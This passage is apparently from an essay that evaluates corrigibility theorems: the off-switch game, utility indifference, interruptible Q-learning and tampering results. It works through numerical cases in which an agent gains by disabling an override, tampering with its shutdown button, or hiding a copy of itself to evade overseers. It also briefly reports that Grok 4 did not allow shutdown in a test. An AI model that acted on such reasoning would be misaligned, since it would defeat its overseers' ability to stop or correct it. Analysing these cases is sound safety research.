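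It should be possible to check a corrigibility premise without already knowing whether the agent resists shutdown. POST partly meets this standard, because trainers can count how often an agent chooses each length of life without knowing how it treats its off switch. The premise that an agent ranks blocking shutdown last doesn't meet it, because the obvious way to check that premise is to see whether the agent blocks shutdown.

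Finding one good condition may not be enough. Alpha puts a small cube on top of a larger one. This solid can be stretched flat, but its total is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, and a later step of the proof fails for the ring-shaped face around the small cube. Corrigibility theorems can also depend on premises that are less visible than the main one. The off-switch game, for example, requires both that the robot is uncertain about what the human wants and that her choices are evidence of it. *The Veto Variable* calls this second premise "itself an engineering commitment", because nobody can work out both a person's goals and how rational she is from her behaviour alone.

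An overseer might stop every action that seems good for her and allow every action that seems bad. She could want the opposite of what we assumed and be choosing perfectly, or want what we assumed and be getting every choice wrong. Her behaviour is the same either way, so designers have to decide in advance how far the robot should trust her.

### Tolerance

Real agents will meet most of these premises only roughly, if at all. In some cases, limits on computing power alone guarantee this. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a proof by Alan Fern and colleagues about an assistant that has to help someone whose goal it can't see. Choosing the assistant's best action is PSPACE-complete even when nothing in the environment is random, which roughly means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. A robot in a complicated version of the off-switch game would therefore have to approximate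 the best policy, so we need to know how much the approximation affects the result.

The yard example shows how sensitive a result can be. The Q-learning agent left its override alone because its code recorded the action that the override had forced on it. Now suppose that the code sometimes makes a mistake and records a forced STOP as WORK. If it mislabels a fraction *m* of the forced actions, the agent's estimate for WORK becomes:

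0.8 / (0.4 + 0.6*m*)

Disabling the override is worth 1.9, so the agent prefers to disable it once *m* exceeds about 3.5%. If disabling it reduced the reward by 0.01 instead of 0.1, an error rate of about 0.3% would be enough.

A sharp threshold like this can be acceptable if developers know where it is and can stay well below it. But the threshold depends on the easiest way to disable the override, and a capable agent may find an easier way than its developers did.

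Economists study a similar problem under the name *robustness*. Sugden's example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin on a checkerboard move whenever too few of their neighbours are like them. The two kinds end up sharply separated even when the required share of similar neighbours is low. Sugden ran the model with several settings and got the same result, and he is confident that a board of triangles or hexagons would give it too. Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni argue in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010) that much of the work of refining economic models is robustness analysis of this kind. They compare it to triangulation, in which several independent methods support the same conclusion.

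This kind of check is useful for corrigibility theorems too, but we also have to vary the premise the conclusion depends on most, not just the minor assumptions. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when the models have a lot in common. For example, utility indifference, safe interruptibility and Neutrality all allow an agent to neglect a decaying switch. None of these agents gains anything from people being able to stop it, so we should expect them all to neglect the switch for much the same reason.

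Sugden adds that robustness checks of this kind only compare models with other models. Even if fifty model cities all become segregated, we still need a reason to think that real cities resemble them.

### The results side by side

The table applies the five questions to the main results. The last four rows are theorems that predict resistance or a conflict between corrigibility and some other requirement. In these rows, "contrast" means that a different agent in the same model would accept shutdown or correction, and "independence" means that someone could check the premise without already knowing that the agent resists.

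| Result | Route | Contrast | Wording | Independence | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a written utility function | No, a small error can reverse it |
| Holtman's safety layer | Yes, but the proof excludes self-change | Yes | Correction term yes, C1 no | Only with a written reward function | No, a large enough bribe reverses it |
| Safely interruptible Q-learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the code | No, the proof covers only the long run |
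| Off-switch game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes for human error, no for a wrong reward function |
| POST and Neutrality | Yes | Yes | POST yes, cost premise no | Partly | No known bound |
| Shutdown instructability | Yes | Yes | No | No | No, one lapse can do unlimited harm |
| Nayebi's ranked scores | Yes, except ignoring a refusal | Yes | No | Doubtful | Only if disobedience is already rare |
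| Counting goals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the environment | No, extra shutdown states can reverse it |
| Equally likely goals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Difficult | Yes |
| Indifference to tampering | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, up to a threshold |
| Caring only about the final state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a written reward function | Yes, up to a threshold |

Every result in the table has a contrast, so comparative force doesn't help us tell them apart. Of the theorems discussed so far, only the toy theorem with *no way to block* clearly lacks one. A contrast is a minimum requirement, and the other questions are more useful for separating the stronger results from the weaker ones.

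#### Where the answers disagree

A result can easily show that its agent behaves differently from another agent while relying on an assumption that is hard to check independently of the conclusion. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* stresses that its agent waits for approval in the same settings where a naive reward maximiser would not. That is true, but to know that a trained agent has the right deference score, developers would need to know that it recognises deference and values it in every situation that might arise, which is close to knowing that it won't resist.

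A premise that doesn't mention resistance can still be impossible to check. The off-switch game is the clearest example. Its premises are about beliefs and information, so they don't assume the conclusion, but nobody can read a trained network's prior probabilities. Conversely, the decisive premise for Carey's small shutdown module is that it stops the robot on command. That premise is about obedience, so it would do badly if judged by its wording, yet engineers might be able to check it by reading every line of the module's code. Whether a premise can be checked independently matters more to a developer than its wording, which is mainly useful as a quick way to spot a problem.

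Safely interruptible Q-learning is the strongest of the reassuring results except on tolerance. Its proof describes what the agent eventually learns, but doesn't show how far the agent may be from that after a million steps. Nayebi's theorem does give a numerical bound, but developers can't apply it without knowing how often the agent disobeys.

Some theorems that predict resistance are less sensitive to errors in their assumptions than the reassuring ones are. Thornley's tampering theorem assumes that an agent doesn't mind tampering at all. But suppose an agent values staying on at 10, and tampering lowers the chance that its shutdown button is pressed from 50% to 10%. Tampering then gains it 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it will tamper unless its aversion to tampering exceeds 4. The theorem's prediction can therefore hold even when its assumption is off by a fairly large amount. Indifference results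 are much more sensitive to such errors, as the toy theorem showed.

This asymmetry is a reason to take the warnings seriously, but it applies only to agents that place a high value on staying switched on. Similarly, counting goals does well on independence partly because it implies so little about any particular agent.

### The limits of a favourable comparison

#### Choosing the comparison agent

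A design can look impressive only because its author compared it with an agent that nobody would build. Most papers compare their design with an expected-utility maximiser whose utility depends only on its task. This is partly a habit from economics. Cartwright (2025), in *Is Economics Queen of the Social Sciences?*, quotes a description of economics in which practitioners must "derive the way people behave from strict maximisation theory" and may not argue by example. Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, warns against accepting an assumption because it is "standard in the literature", and that warning also applies to the choice of comparison agent.

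Researchers disagree about which comparison is realistic. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that agents will usually treat their goals as settled rather than uncertain, which would make the ordinary maximiser a fair comparison, but it acknowledges rival views. Thorstad focuses mainly on cases where an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and he points out that such a catastrophe would hinder many goals. An agent with one of those goals might have its own reasons to stop, even if it resisted shutdown in more ordinary cases.

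Developers could also take a model trained by today's methods and tell it clearly to allow shutdown. In the maths test, this was enough for GPT-5 but not for Grok 4. A new design should do better than this kind of baseline in the same tests, and a theorem that compares the design only with a paperclip maximiser can't show that it would.

#### Closing one route and opening another

A favourable ranking within a model is not evidence about ways of resisting shutdown that the model leaves out, and a design that prevents one way of resisting can push the agent towards a worse one. Suppose the overseers are certain to press the button, and the agent assigns a utility of 100 to carrying on and 0 to being shut down. Blocking the button lowers its utility by 1, and the overseers have an 80% chance of noticing and cutting the power. Hiding a copy of itself lowers its utility by 80, but the overseers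 have only a 10% chance of stopping the copy. The agent's expected utility is 19 if it blocks the button and 10 if it hides a copy, so a design that prevents only blocking would lead it to hide a copy.

LEAVE: 0

BLOCK: 0.2 × 100 − 1 = 19

HIDE A COPY: 0.9 × 100 − 80 = 10

The agent blocks the button, and the overseers still stop it 80% of the time. A designer then gives the agent a penalty of 20 for blocking, which lowers the value of blocking to −1. If the model contains only LEAVE and BLOCK, the redesigned agent leaves the button alone and shutdown always succeeds. The theorem would have a route, a contrast and a clear improvement. But if the agent can also hide a copy, the redesigned agent does that instead, and the overseers' chance of stopping it falls from 80% under the original design to 10%.

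The example doesn't show that penalties usually backfire. If hiding a copy lowered the redesigned agent's utility by more than 90, the agent would leave the button alone. But the designer has to know about the other routes and how attractive they are to the agent, and the original theorem includes neither fact.

#### An agent that passes and is useless

A design can also do well on all five questions without being worth building. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes an agent, studied by Jarryd Martin and colleagues, that receives a negative reward in every state except permanent shutdown, where its reward is zero. The agent therefore shuts down as soon as it can.

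The agent could stay away from the shutdown state, and an agent with positive rewards would. The premise is about rewards and doesn't mention resistance. A designer could write the rewards down, and small errors in them wouldn't matter as long as they stayed negative. So this is a substantive result, but the agent shuts itself down instead of doing any work. The five questions help us judge whether a theorem is informative, but we need a separate test of usefulness before calling the design good.

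### How realistic do the assumptions have to be?

These questions should not become a general demand for realistic assumptions. Cartwright (2009), in *The vanity of rigour in economics*, holds that critics have been unfair to economics for using unrealistic assumptions. She compares economic models to Galilean experiments, in which a scientist removes influences such as air resistance to see what one cause does by itself. A grid with one button and one reward can serve the same purpose.

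Some results need hardly any realism because they only have to supply a counterexample. Schelling's checkerboard model can refute the claim that sharp segregation *must* come from strong prejudice, even though it is much simpler than a real city. Audere's proof about couriers and warring kings works the same way, because one strange situation is enough to show that its two conditions conflict. Carey's robot with a sign error is also a useful counterexample, whether or not anyone makes that error in practice.

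Some economists defend unrealistic models more broadly. The Incidental Economist's *Why economics is case-based* quotes a paper by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler, who treat a model as a case to reason from, like a historical episode or an experiment. On this view, a model can't be wrong as long as its mathematics is correct. This is a sensible way to treat the off-switch game or the paperclip example, but someone still has to decide whether a new AI system is similar enough to the case for the lesson to apply.

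Sugden argues that we can draw conclusions from a model more confidently when the world it describes could be real, given what we know about how things work. He compares such a model to a realistic novel, whose characters are invented but must behave believably. Akerlof's sellers pass this test because people selling cars often know more than buyers. An agent with a slight, unexplained aversion to every form of resistance seems less believable than one whose learning rule happens to ignore interruptions.

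#### Simplifications that do the work

The reason an assumption is unrealistic also matters. Some assumptions remove a distraction, as when a model ignores the weather. Others are included because the author couldn't complete the proof without them, and these can make a result look more general than it is. Sugden asks what we would have to remove from a real city, such as Norwich, to turn it into a checkerboard. There is no good answer, because Schelling invented the checkerboard rather than simplifying a real city. Using a checkerboard does little harm if other layouts give the same result.

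Orseau and Armstrong's proofs for Q-learning assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption is standard in learning theory and can be harmless in other applications, but here it rules out permanent shutdown, the case many readers most want to know about.

#### When a conclusion leaves its assumptions behind

Pfleiderer calls a model a "chameleon" when its assumptions have a doubtful connection to the real world but people apply its conclusions there without enough scrutiny. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes his account of how this starts. An author builds a "bookshelf model" whose terms sound as though they refer to real things and whose assumptions are just plausible enough that nobody dismisses them at once. Someone else can then use the conclusion without its assumptions.

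Both reassuring results and warnings in corrigibility research are vulnerable to this. A reader could conclude from Holtman's abstract that a safety layer makes advanced agents corrigible, and forget about C1. Warnings can be misread too. Thorstad quotes Turner and colleagues as saying that agents that maximise their long-run average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". But their theorem doesn't include any people who might try to deactivate the agent, and "generally" refers to a count of possible goals. Turner and colleagues do label their next claim, about agents taking resources from others, as a conjecture.

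Pfleiderer rejects the economist Milton Friedman's argument that we should judge a model by its predictions and not by its assumptions. He also rejects the idea that all models deserve equal standing until they are conclusively tested. His objections are especially strong for corrigibility results. If a theorem predicts that a powerful agent will accept shutdown, the most direct test is to build the agent and try to stop it when it has a real chance to resist, and a failed test could be a disaster. mathbabe's *Chameleon models* (2014) argues that assumptions matter more when the stakes are larger.

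Stating the conditions every time the conclusion appears helps prevent misuse. "Q-learning agents do not resist interruption" is easy to misuse because it leaves them out. It is safer to write that a Q-learning agent doesn't learn to disable an override when disabling it reduces its reward, people always restart it, and its code records what it actually did. An engineer could also use the longer sentence as a checklist.
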